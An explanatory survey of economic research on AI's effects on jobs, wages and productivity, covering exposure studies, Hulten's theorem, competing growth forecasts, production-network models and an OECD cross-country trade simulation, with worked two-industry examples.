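If AI takes over part of a job, employers may need fewer people to do it, but AI may also help them grow and need more people overall. A comparison of occupations combines the two effects. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*.

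One study used résumés to identify the employees who build AI systems at each firm and to find out what those systems do. It then compared descriptions of the systems with descriptions of tasks to calculate an AI exposure score for each occupation at each firm, rather than a single national score for each occupation. The data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as machine learning for prediction.

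Hampole and colleagues used the universities where each firm has traditionally recruited as an instrumental variable, to account for differences between firms that adopt AI and those that don't. Suppose one bank hires mostly from a university that starts producing many AI graduates, and another hires from one that doesn't. The first bank can then adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

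They found three effects on employment:

- When AI could do more of an occupation's tasks on average, firms needed fewer people in it. One standard deviation more exposure reduced the occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years.
- For a given average, the occupation did better if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. One standard deviation more concentration raised its share by about 7.5%. Software that completely takes over expense reports frees people for the rest of their work, whereas a system that does a bit of everything leaves them with less to move on to.
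- Firms that adopted AI grew faster in revenue, profits and employment, and hired more people in general.

The combined effects of AI on employment are small. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. But these occupations' share of all jobs rose slightly after accounting for the faster growth of firms that adopted AI. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years.

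AI could do almost none of food preparation workers' tasks, but they also lost employment share because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly. This is a problem for any study that uses such workers to show what would have happened without AI.

### The missing intercept

In the difference-in-differences equation, d(t) absorbs everything that happened to both groups. This is useful when the common event is a recession. But if AI affects both groups, for instance by lowering prices that everyone pays, d(t) absorbs that effect too, and the estimate leaves it out. Economists call this the *missing intercept*, because the constant term in a regression is called the intercept.

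Suppose the half of the economy that is exposed to AI gains 5%. The other half gains 3%, because the inputs it buys from exposed industries get cheaper. Comparing the two halves gives 5% − 3% = 2%. Someone who concludes that the exposed half gained 2% and the rest gained nothing gets a national gain of 1%, but the true average is 4%.

The comparison can also overstate the average effect. If exposed industries gain 5% at the expense of the others, which lose 5%, the comparison gives an effect of 10%, while the true average is zero.

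| Effect on the exposed half | Effect on the other half | Estimate | Estimate scaled up | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | None | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| +5% | +3%, from cheaper inputs | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| +5% | −5%, from lost sales | 10% | 5% | 0% |

In all three rows:

true average = exposed share × estimate + effect on the unexposed

The comparison gives the estimate and the exposure scores give the exposed share, but neither measures the effect on the unexposed. More data does not help, because the estimate in the second row would still be 2% even with 20 years of records on every worker in the country. Interference in an experiment creates the same problem, but here it extends to everyone who buys from, sells to or competes for workers with an exposed industry.

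The same gap between more and less exposed occupations can reflect very different effects on total employment, as payroll figures for workers aged 22–25 show. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 57% of this group's employment in November 2022. Employment then fell 11% in those occupations and grew 10% in the others, a relative decline of 19%, while the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%. If employment would have grown 10% in every occupation without AI, AI has made the group's total employment about 11% lower. But if it would have fallen 1.9% in every occupation, AI has only moved young people out of exposed jobs and into others. In that case it has not reduced their total employment, though some of them may have ended up in worse jobs.

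Johnston and Makridis's 7% estimate has a similar weakness. Because they compare the same industry across states, their estimate leaves out any gain that AI brings to an industry nationwide, which would make the 7% too low as a measure of the total gain. But if exposed firms in Texas win customers from rivals in Oklahoma, the estimate goes up while the industry's national output stays the same. We can't tell from the 7% which effect is larger.

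Forecasts built on such comparisons have the same limit. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) matched patents with census jobs data going back to the 19th century. Based on the results, they predict that AI will shift demand toward occupations with lower pay, less education and more men, the reverse of the 20th-century trend. This is a prediction about relative demand, so it could come true whether overall demand for workers rises or falls.

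### From regions to the whole country

Some economists compare places. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 722 US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Few data exist on AI use by area, so Huang estimated it from each area's industries:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in the industry's AI adoption)

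A local boom could increase both hiring and AI adoption, so Huang used only the part of exposure predicted by the area's industries in 1990 and by AI adoption in Europe. Between 2010 and 2021, one standard deviation more exposure lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by about 1 percentage point and average pay by 2.3%, relative to other areas. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2024) also found that AI reduced employment in more exposed areas between 2000 and 2020.

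These estimates also have a missing intercept. If AI raises national income, people everywhere spend more on haircuts and restaurant meals, but comparing areas misses the jobs this creates in all of them. To include those jobs, Huang built a model in which areas trade with each other and firms can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which then does some tasks more cheaply than people. Huang set the model's parameters to reproduce the estimated differences between areas, then calculated the national effect when national income and profits also change.

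The national effect can have the opposite sign from the regional one. If AI does its tasks 27% more cheaply than people, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand raises the share of people with jobs by 0.14 percentage points and pay by about 1%. With smaller savings, AI replaces more jobs than higher incomes create, and both employment and pay can fall. For savings below 30%, the change in the share of people with jobs ranges from −0.2 to +0.15 percentage points.

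The answer therefore depends heavily on the 27% figure, which doesn't come from the regional data. It is an average from two experiments with generative AI, while the regional data end in 2021, before most firms had it. The model also assumes that people can't move between areas, that shipping goods and changing jobs cost nothing, and that AI can automate the same share of tasks in every industry. It predicts that national output rises by more than 5% when one more firm in a thousand adopts AI, which is hard to believe.

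Moving and commuting can distort even the relative estimates, as *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned about its own regional comparison. If people who lose work in Seattle move to Spokane and push down pay there, the difference in pay between the two cities will understate the harm. A model could allow for this, but it would need to specify how readily people move and what each area buys from the others.

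## Adding up gains by each industry's share of sales

Comparisons between groups leave out whatever AI does for everyone, so some economists calculate the national total directly. That sounds harder, since a saving on accounts might have to be traced from the accountants to a bakery and on to people who buy bread. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that nobody needs to trace it if the economy is efficient, meaning that no reshuffling of workers and materials could produce more of what people want. It is enough to know how much each industry's productivity rose and how much the industry sells:

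growth in national productivity = sum over industries of (industry's sales / GDP × growth in industry's productivity)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or TFP. An industry's *sales share* is its sales divided by GDP. It is also called the *Domar weight*, after Evsey Domar, the economist who proposed it in 1961. If the country's labor and capital stay the same, GDP grows by the same percentage as national productivity.

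Hulten's theorem is attractive because people can use it without knowing who buys from whom, how readily buyers switch between products or how far prices fall.

### A two-industry economy

Suppose a software industry uses only labor to make $50 billion of software and sells all of it to a services industry. The services industry adds $50 billion of labor and sells $100 billion of services to households.

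| Industry | Software bought | Labor | Sales | Value added | Sales share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Services | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

GDP, the total value added, is 100. The sales shares add up to 1.5 because software counts once when services firms buy it and again as part of what households pay for services.

If the software industry becomes 10% more productive, the theorem implies that GDP rises by 0.5 × 10% = 5%. The same programmers produce 5 more units of software, which services firms use to produce 5 more units of services.

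A 10% gain in services raises GDP by 1 × 10% = 10%. Weighting by value added instead of sales would give only 5%. Sales are the right weight because the services industry gets 10% more out of everything it uses, including the 50 of software it buys, so its output rises from 100 to 110.

If both industries gain 10%, GDP rises by 15%, which is more than either industry gained. Hulten attributed this to extra output in one industry becoming extra input for others, which increases their output too. Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, argued that this magnification is mostly an illusion created by the choice of measure. The services industry's extra 10 of output is 10% of its sales but 20% of its value added. With gains measured against value added, GDP rises by 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, an ordinary average. Either method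 works, as long as gains measured against sales are not given value-added weights.

### Why the links drop out

Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a short modern proof. Suppose an industry's technology improves by 1% and nobody changes what they do. The industry makes 1% more from the same inputs, and the extra output is worth:

price × quantity × 1% = sales × 1%

When an industry improves, workers move between industries and buyers switch products. But in an efficient economy, the last hour of work already adds the same value in every industry, so moving an hour from one to another gains nothing. A small improvement causes only small moves, which add a negligible amount compared with the direct effect. Mathematicians call this the *envelope theorem*.

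The price also has to equal what one more unit is worth to households, whether they buy it themselves or buy something made with it. Competition ensures this in the two-industry economy, where services firms pay for software exactly what the last unit adds to their output. The links between industries are therefore already in the prices. Dividing the extra output by GDP gives the theorem:

growth in GDP = (sales / GDP) × 1%

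### From industries to cognitive work

AI helps with particular kinds of work that are spread over many industries. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reasoned that if generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for about 60% of value added, national productivity rises by 0.6 × 30% = 18%. They cited Hulten's theorem, but their 60% is a share of wages in GDP, which seems to be the wrong weight.

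Haskel (2025), in *AI and productivity*, explained why it is the right one. If AI makes an industry's workers more productive, the industry's TFP rises only in proportion to wages as a share of its sales. Multiplying that by the industry's sales share cancels the sales:

(wages / industry's sales) × (industry's sales / GDP) = wages / GDP

In the two-industry economy, suppose AI makes services workers 10% more productive but does not improve the software they use. Wages are half of the industry's sales, so its TFP rises by 5%, and so does GDP. A 10% gain in services can therefore raise GDP by 10% or 5%, depending on whether it applies to all inputs or only to labor. The studies of AI users include both kinds of gain. The retail experiments measured sales with all inputs unchanged, while the 15% gain for customer support agents was in issues resolved per hour of work.

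Reaching 18% also requires all cognitive work to get the full 30% gain. In practice, AI can't do some of that work, and setting it up for some of the rest costs more than it's worth.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared in 2024, allowed for both limits by multiplying four numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula a few months later and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two sets of inputs side by side:

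| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years (product)** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

No single input explains the gap, but the biggest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu used the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, while Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that scored the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. That study counted tasks, not their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assumed the two would be similar.

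Acemoglu's 23% came from research on computer vision, which estimated how many visual tasks US firms could profitably automate at then-current costs. Aghion and Bunel started from the same research but assumed computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. Their approach seems more sensible here, since a ten-year forecast should allow for falling costs.

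Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging a 14% gain for customer support agents and a 40% gain for professionals doing writing tasks. For the support agents, Aghion and Bunel used the gain of about 25% reached after a few months. They also added an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow.

Both forecasts were uncertain. Aghion and Bunel got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, using the lowest and highest values they found for each input. Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% was probably too high and preferred a figure below 0.53%. His reason was that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer, and AI might save less on tasks that depend heavily on context.

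### What later evidence implies for the inputs

Both forecasts are more than two years old. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put newer figures into much the same formula in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute. They estimated that by mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it for about 10% of the work on those tasks, or about 1.4% of all work. They also set out three scenarios for 2030 but don't assign them probabilities.

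In the next table, the share of work done with AI combines the first two inputs, and the last column multiplies across each row:

| Estimate | Share of work done with AI | Gain per task | Labor share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, over ten years | 30% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 0.30–0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25–0.38% |
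| Modest scenario, 2030 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 12% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14.4% |

On these figures, AI had produced between 40% and 60% of Acemoglu's ten-year maximum of 0.66% by mid-2026. Even the modest scenario passes that maximum by 2030. The maximum therefore looks too low, although the mid-2026 estimate is uncertain. Its 10% figure is a judgment based on surveys of how many firms use AI, adjusted downward because most of those firms use it for few tasks. If the true figure were 5%, the gain so far would be half as large.

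Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is harder to judge. It requires AI to be involved in 30% of all work by the mid-2030s, about 20 times the mid-2026 share. Their 60% for exposure now seems reasonable as an upper limit, since Korinek and colleagues assume that all cognitive work, 62% of the total, will eventually be within AI's reach. The uncertainty is in how quickly firms will use AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasters, similarly found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how fast AI will improve.

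The gain per task was probably too low in both 2024 forecasts, partly because they averaged time savings and output gains as if they were equivalent. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* that finishing a task in 40% less time means producing 67% more in the same time (1 / 0.6 = 1.67), not 40% more. Across seven studies, the average gain is 37% as originally reported and 57% when every result is converted to extra output. Replacing 40% with 67% in Acemoglu's average raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 1%, but this closes little of the gap with Aghion and Bunel's forecast.

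Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reported a much larger gain per task. It used Claude's own estimates of how long tasks take and found that Claude sped them up by about 80%, enough to add 1.8% a year to US labor productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026) compared this with Acemoglu's forecast and attributed the entire gap to the difference in gain per task. The 80% is hard to reconcile with gains measured inside firms, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic's productivity estimate fell by about half once it accounted for tasks at which Claude fails. The 0.30 to 0.45 that Korinek and colleagues use is a better guide to what AI users were gaining in mid-2026.

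According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu still argues that automation pays off only when machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of integrating them can use up the saving. He now puts more emphasis on AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before. The formula can't count those gains in advance, because a service that doesn't exist yet has no sales and therefore a weight of zero.

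### Large changes

The envelope argument holds only for small productivity changes, because large ones shift sales shares. Suppose an industry's costs fall so far that its sales share drops from 10% to 5%. The next 1% productivity gain there adds 0.05% to GDP, whereas the first added 0.1%. This happens when the industry's product and other goods are complements, so people buy only a little more of it as its price falls. If they are good substitutes, people buy so much more that the sales share rises, and the formula understates the gain.

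Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimated the formula's error when changes are large. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for changing shares almost triples the estimated effect on world output. Oil was hard to replace, so its share of spending rose sharply as it became scarce. Over longer periods, spending shifts toward industries whose productivity grows slowly, a pattern economists call *Baumol's cost disease*. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this shift reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

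AI makes some tasks cheaper while others stay slow, so the formula probably overstates the gain, the reverse of the oil case. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the error is fairly small. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. Even in the extreme scenario, the MIT Stone Center's comparison shows 14.4% by the formula against a published 13.4%. These errors are minor compared with the disagreement over inputs, but they depend on the assumption that tasks are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. The bottleneck between writing code and releasing software suggests that some tasks are much harder to replace. The effect of large changes in the two-industry economy also depends on how hard substitution is, which a supply-chain model has to specify.

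### Market power, unpaid spillovers and investment

Market power lets an industry charge well above cost. Society would then gain from moving workers into that industry, so reallocation no longer has a negligible effect. A productivity gain that draws workers in raises GDP by more than the formula predicts, and one that pushes them out raises it by less. Aghion and Bunel warned that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, which could hold back growth.

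Unpaid spillovers cause a different error, because a product's price then leaves out part of its value. New ideas are the most important case, since people who build on a discovery often pay nothing for it. Aghion and Bunel excluded AI's effect on research and said their estimate could be a lower bound for that reason. Korinek and colleagues included research and found that it adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because physical steps such as experiments still take time. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so this too is probably a lower bound. Spillovers can also be harmful. Acemoglu gives the example of AI that manipulates people online, which can add to GDP while leaving them worse off.

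The theorem also holds labor and capital fixed, but higher productivity encourages firms to invest, so GDP can grow by much more than TFP. In the substantial scenario, TFP is about 3% higher in 2030 and GDP is 8.3% higher, mostly because the economy has more capital.

Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, extended the theorem to cover investment, assuming only that production is efficient. They found that sales shares predict the immediate effect of a productivity gain well, but predict its effect over the following years less well. A gain in restaurants and hotels raises GDP mostly at once, while a gain in construction keeps adding to GDP because other industries use buildings for years. Goods make up less than a third of the US economy, yet over three years productivity gains in goods industries have a larger total effect than gains in services. Two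 industries with equal sales shares and equal productivity gains from AI could therefore add quite different amounts to GDP by 2030.

### A total without recipients

Hulten likened the spread of a productivity gain to tax incidence. In the two-industry economy, the software industry becomes more productive, but households see the output of services rise. Hulten noted that working out which industries expand in a larger economy requires knowing how readily buyers substitute one product for another. The theorem makes that information unnecessary for calculating the total gain.

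The formula also doesn't show who receives the income. Korinek and colleagues call this "a separate question" and illustrate it with two versions of the substantial scenario. All four numbers in the formula are the same in both versions, and TFP rises by about 3%. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, the whole gain goes to workers, and the average wage is about 5.5% higher than it would have been without AI. If investors supply capital more slowly, its owners earn a higher return and the average wage is only 1.9% higher.

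## Tracing gains through supply chains with equilibrium models

The same 3% productivity gain can raise the average wage by 5.5% or by 1.9%, so we can't tell from a national total who receives it. Economists who model supply chains argue that we can't tell by studying one market at a time either, because who gains depends on the whole network of purchases, including the parts where nobody uses AI. A software firm's price is a cost to the accountant who buys from it, and the accountant's fee is a cost to a bakery. The wages each can pay depend on how much its customers buy.

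Baqaee (2021), in *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics*, describes how changes in costs pass through this network from suppliers to their customers as changes in prices. Changes in sales pass the other way and end up in what workers and owners earn. A model has to include both effects to work out who benefits from a gain and by how much.

### From purchases to prices

An *input-output table* records what each industry buys from every other industry. For the two-industry economy of software and services, dividing each purchase by the buyer's sales gives:

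| Buyer | Spent on software, per $1 of sales | Spent on services | Spent on labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Services | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |

Competition keeps each industry's price equal to its cost. If wages stay the same, then:

change in price = change in own costs + sum over suppliers of (share of sales spent on supplier × change in supplier's price)

Suppose AI makes the software industry 10% more productive. Its price falls by 10%. Services firms spend half of their sales on software, so their price falls by 5%. (Strictly, getting 10% more from the same labor cuts the cost per unit by 9.1%. These are first-order results, which ignore such differences and are exact only for very small changes.)

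Here the chain ends after one step, because software firms buy nothing from services firms. Real supply chains have loops. Suppose software firms instead spend 20 cents of each dollar of sales on services such as accounting, and 80 cents on labor. The saving then goes around in circles, getting smaller each time:

| Step | Software price | Services price |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms become more productive | −10% | |
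| Services firms pay less for software | | −5% |
| Software firms pay less for services | −1% | |
| Services firms pay less for software again | | −0.5% |
| All later steps | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| **Total** | **−11.1%** | **−5.6%** |

Nobody has to calculate the steps one by one. Write Ω for the table of what each industry spends on the others per dollar of sales, and I for a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ω covers purchases from direct suppliers, Ω² covers purchases from suppliers' suppliers, and so on. Adding them all up gives the *Leontief inverse*, named after the economist Wassily Leontief:

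I + Ω + Ω² + Ω³ + … = (I − Ω)^−1

For the economy with the loop, it is:

| | 1% saving in software | 1% saving in services |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in software price | 1.11% | 0.22% |
| Fall in services price | 0.56% | 1.11% |

Multiplying the first column by ten gives the totals from the previous table.

Bahal and Lenzo (2022) explain in *How Production Networks Amplify Shocks* that an economy's sales shares are its households' spending shares multiplied by the Leontief inverse. Without the loop, households spend everything on services, so the sales shares used in Hulten's theorem are the services row of the inverse, 0.5 and 1. Each sales share adds up every route from an industry to households, so two industries with the same share can affect the rest of the economy through quite different customers.

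### Who gains in the two-industry economy

If workers can move freely between the industries in the economy without the loop, wages must be the same in both, since otherwise people would leave the worse-paid one. Relative to wages, software is 10% cheaper and services are 5% cheaper. Households buy only services, so all workers can buy 5% more with their pay, including services workers who have never used AI.

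This result doesn't depend on how readily services firms can replace labor with software. The elasticity of substitution between the two only affects how many people change industry. At an elasticity of 0.5, software use doesn't rise enough when the price falls to keep every programmer busy, so about 2.5% of them move to services.

Now suppose that nobody can change industry, perhaps because retraining takes years. The software workers produce 10% more software. Software is half of the cost of services, so output of services rises by 5%, and total real income rises by 5% as before. The split takes three more steps:

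1. Services firms will use 10% more software per worker only if software gets cheaper relative to their workers' wages. By the definition of the elasticity σ, the relative price must fall by 10% / σ.
2. Software workers receive all of their industry's sales. They sell 10% more at that lower price, so their income changes by 10% − 10% / σ relative to that of services workers.
3. Each group starts with half of all income, so the average of their two gains must be 5%.

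Solving for the two gains gives:

software workers' gain = 10% − 5% / σ

services workers' gain = 5% / σ

| Elasticity of substitution | Software workers | Services workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7.5% | +2.5% | +5% |
| 1 | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | +10% | +5% |
| 0.25 | −10% | +20% | +5% |

Below 0.5, the people who use AI lose from it. The price of what they make falls by more than their output rises, as can happen to farmers after a good harvest. In the 0.5 row, a researcher comparing exposed workers with unexposed ones would find that AI had lowered the exposed group's relative income by 10%, even though nobody was worse off.

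The break-even elasticity also depends on the size of the industry. If software makes up a share s of the cost of services, software workers lose whenever σ is below 1 − s. When software is a tenth of the cost, they lose unless σ is at least 0.9. A small group of specialists who can't switch jobs is therefore more likely to lose when AI makes all of them more productive at once.

Most real cases lie between these two extremes. Over time, people retrain or retire and new graduates choose other careers, so the results for fixed workers are a better guide to the first few years, and the results for mobile workers are a better guide to the long run. An equilibrium model compares the economy before and after this adjustment but doesn't show how long it takes.

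### When gains are large

The sales-share rule gives the right total in all of these cases because a 10% gain is fairly small. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate how the rule fails for larger changes by comparing Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Under the rule, a disaster at either would do the same damage. But shoppers can go to another store, while few businesses can manage without electricity, so a shortage would sharply raise its price and its share of spending.

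To correct for this, they use the average of the old and new sales shares:

growth in GDP ≈ (old sales share + new sales share) / 2 × growth in the industry's productivity

This correction is what nearly triples their estimate for the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

In the two-industry economy with an elasticity of 0.5, the exact results for a large change in software productivity are:

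| Software productivity | GDP by the sales-share rule | GDP if workers can move | GDP if workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +41% | +37% | +33% |
| Halves | −29% | −31% | −33% |

The first column of results keeps the weight at 0.5 throughout and compounds the growth. When productivity doubles and workers can't move, software's sales fall from 50% of GDP to 33%, so later improvements raise GDP by less than earlier ones. Moving workers out of software recovers part of the shortfall from the first column. If they can't move, software workers lose 11% of their income, while services workers gain 78%.

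Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, whereas firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If one accounting firm gets much better software, it wins customers and its sales share grows. If every accounting firm gets the software, the price of accounting falls and the industry's sales share probably shrinks. A sales-share calculation can therefore understate what AI is worth to the first adopter and overstate what it is worth once the whole industry has it.

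All of this assumes that prices equal costs. Where market power keeps prices above costs, the details of the network matter even for small changes, and the effect can be large. Baqaee estimates that eliminating firms' markups would have raised US productivity by about 20% in 2015.

### The scarcest task

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy whose output depends on many complementary tasks. They call the tasks "weak links" because even if AI made some of them almost free and their output unlimited, the others would still limit total output. The formula has the same form as the one for code and human review, in which unlimited code raised software releases by only 26%.

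Suppose the tasks that AI takes over account for a share s of GDP, and AI does them with infinite productivity. If nothing else changes:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to the work that software does now, which is about 2% of GDP, and to half of all the work people are paid for, which is about a third of GDP:

| Elasticity between tasks | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
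|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

They prefer an elasticity of 0.3. (For cognitive work they report a gain of 18%, slightly below what the formula gives.) One reason is that most studies find an elasticity between capital and labor of 0.3 to 0.7, which should be an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income paid for computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. This is a good argument, although most of the period predates the boom in AI spending.

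The 19% also looks too low because "if nothing else changes" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Many of them wouldn't be as productive, at least at first, so the gain is probably between 19% and 48% if the elasticity is 0.3, though the choice of elasticity matters even more.

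Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with workers moving between tasks and AI helping to produce new ideas. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the model omits something, but the gap between the two simulations shows how much projected growth depends on whether AI resembles earlier automation. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

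Weak links affect who gains from AI as well as how fast the economy grows. In the simulation where 3% of tasks always need a person, machines end up doing the other 97%, but their owners' share of income eventually falls to zero. This happens because machine work becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the last 3%. If AI can eventually do every task, the owners' share rises to 100%. In the slower simulation, however, the two paths hardly diverge for 75 years.

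### Gains that cross borders

The most detailed attempt to follow AI gains through actual supply chains is *AI Meets Trade*, a study for the OECD by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026). It models 76 countries and the rest of the world, with 45 industries in each, so its input-output table has nearly 3,500 rows. A Turkish carmaker, for instance, combines Turkish labor and capital with metals, plastics and business services, each bought from several countries.

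They start with a productivity gain for each industry in each country over ten years:

productivity gain = 30% gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

The resulting gains range from about 1% in industries such as farming and fishing to more than 10% in finance, telecommunications and IT services. The model then calculates all prices, wages, purchases and trade flows after these gains. Workers can change industry but not country, and capital stays in its industry, so the model lies between the two extremes of the two-industry economy.

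Filippucci and colleagues use three scenarios for how fast firms adopt AI, based on how earlier technologies spread. The gains are additions to annual growth in real income per person across OECD countries:

| Scenario | AI spreads as fast as | What AI can do | Gain, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | What language models could do alone in 2023 | 0.03–0.4 |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | The same, plus software built on the models | 0.1–0.95 |
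| Fast | Mobile phones | The same, plus software built on the models | 0.2–1.2 |

In the medium scenario, which the study treats as central, a country at the top of the range would be about 10% richer after ten years than without further AI adoption, and a country at the bottom would be 1% richer. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top because they have large finance and IT industries, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. A third of each figure comes from a simple allowance for extra investment, which the study adds after running the trade model.

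Differences in adoption affect countries' gains more than differences in industries do. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, instead of about 0.1. But the adoption figures are uncertain. Many countries have no comparable surveys, so Filippucci and colleagues predicted adoption from things like internet access and skills. For India this gave a current rate of 0.04%. Other surveys suggested that India and China were ahead of the United States, so the study mostly uses a rate of about 9% for both.

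### Cheaper imports and tougher competitors

To find out where each country's gain comes from, Filippucci and colleagues split it into three parts:

gain = savings made at home + savings made abroad + effect of gaining or losing competitiveness

Applying the Leontief inverse to what the country's households buy gives the first two parts, which can include savings that pass through several countries. If a German chemical firm cuts its costs, a Chinese plastics factory may pay less for chemicals, and a German carmaker may then pay less for Chinese plastic. The part of the saving that reaches German car buyers counts as made at home because it began in Germany.

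Savings made abroad account for up to half of the total gain in central and eastern European countries, and for even more in parts of Latin America. But a country that relied on these savings without adopting AI itself would typically gain little. When the study reruns the model for each country, with no AI adoption there and normal adoption everywhere else, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year. Its imports get just as cheap as before, but its own firms face cheaper rivals at home and abroad, and the lost sales and lower export prices cancel nearly all of the benefit.

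The two-industry economy helps to explain why. Workers can't move between countries, so a country without AI is in the position of the services workers, who gained 5% / σ. Within an economy, software and labor are complements, so σ is low and the group without AI gets most of the gain. But buyers can replace British financial services with American ones fairly easily, so σ is higher between countries. If σ is 5, the group without AI gains only 1%. People who don't use AI therefore gain much less when they compete with AI users than when they supply something that AI makes more valuable.

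How much a country loses by not adopting AI depends on what it exports. The United Kingdom, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports IT services, lose about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness, about a quarter of what they gain by adopting. Norway and Australia are also vulnerable, even though AI does little for mining and oil directly, because buyers can easily switch between suppliers of the same commodity.

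Firms may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers without paying for the knowledge, which is called a spillover. Filippucci and colleagues find modest effects when they assume that AI know-how spreads across borders like patented inventions. With spillovers about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples. They chose the stronger spillovers to see what faster catching up would imply, so the result isn't evidence that know-how will spread that fast.

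The study gives each country a single typical household, so it is more informative about which countries gain than about who gains within them. It also leaves out the industry that makes AI. Filippucci and colleagues argue this is reasonable as long as competition among vendors keeps prices low. If vendors could charge much more than their costs, part of the gain the model assigns to Greece or Mexico would go to the vendors' owners, many of them in the United States.

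### Borrowed elasticities

Filippucci and colleagues took their elasticities from earlier research, some of which used changes in tariffs or natural disasters to see how buyers react. Critics often call the elasticities in these models guesses, which is a bit unfair, but the earlier studies measured how firms responded to events other than AI. For substitution between different inputs, the model uses values of 0.05 to 0.2, drawn partly from a study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Firms that couldn't replace a missing part within months after the earthquake may well be able to redesign a product over ten years.

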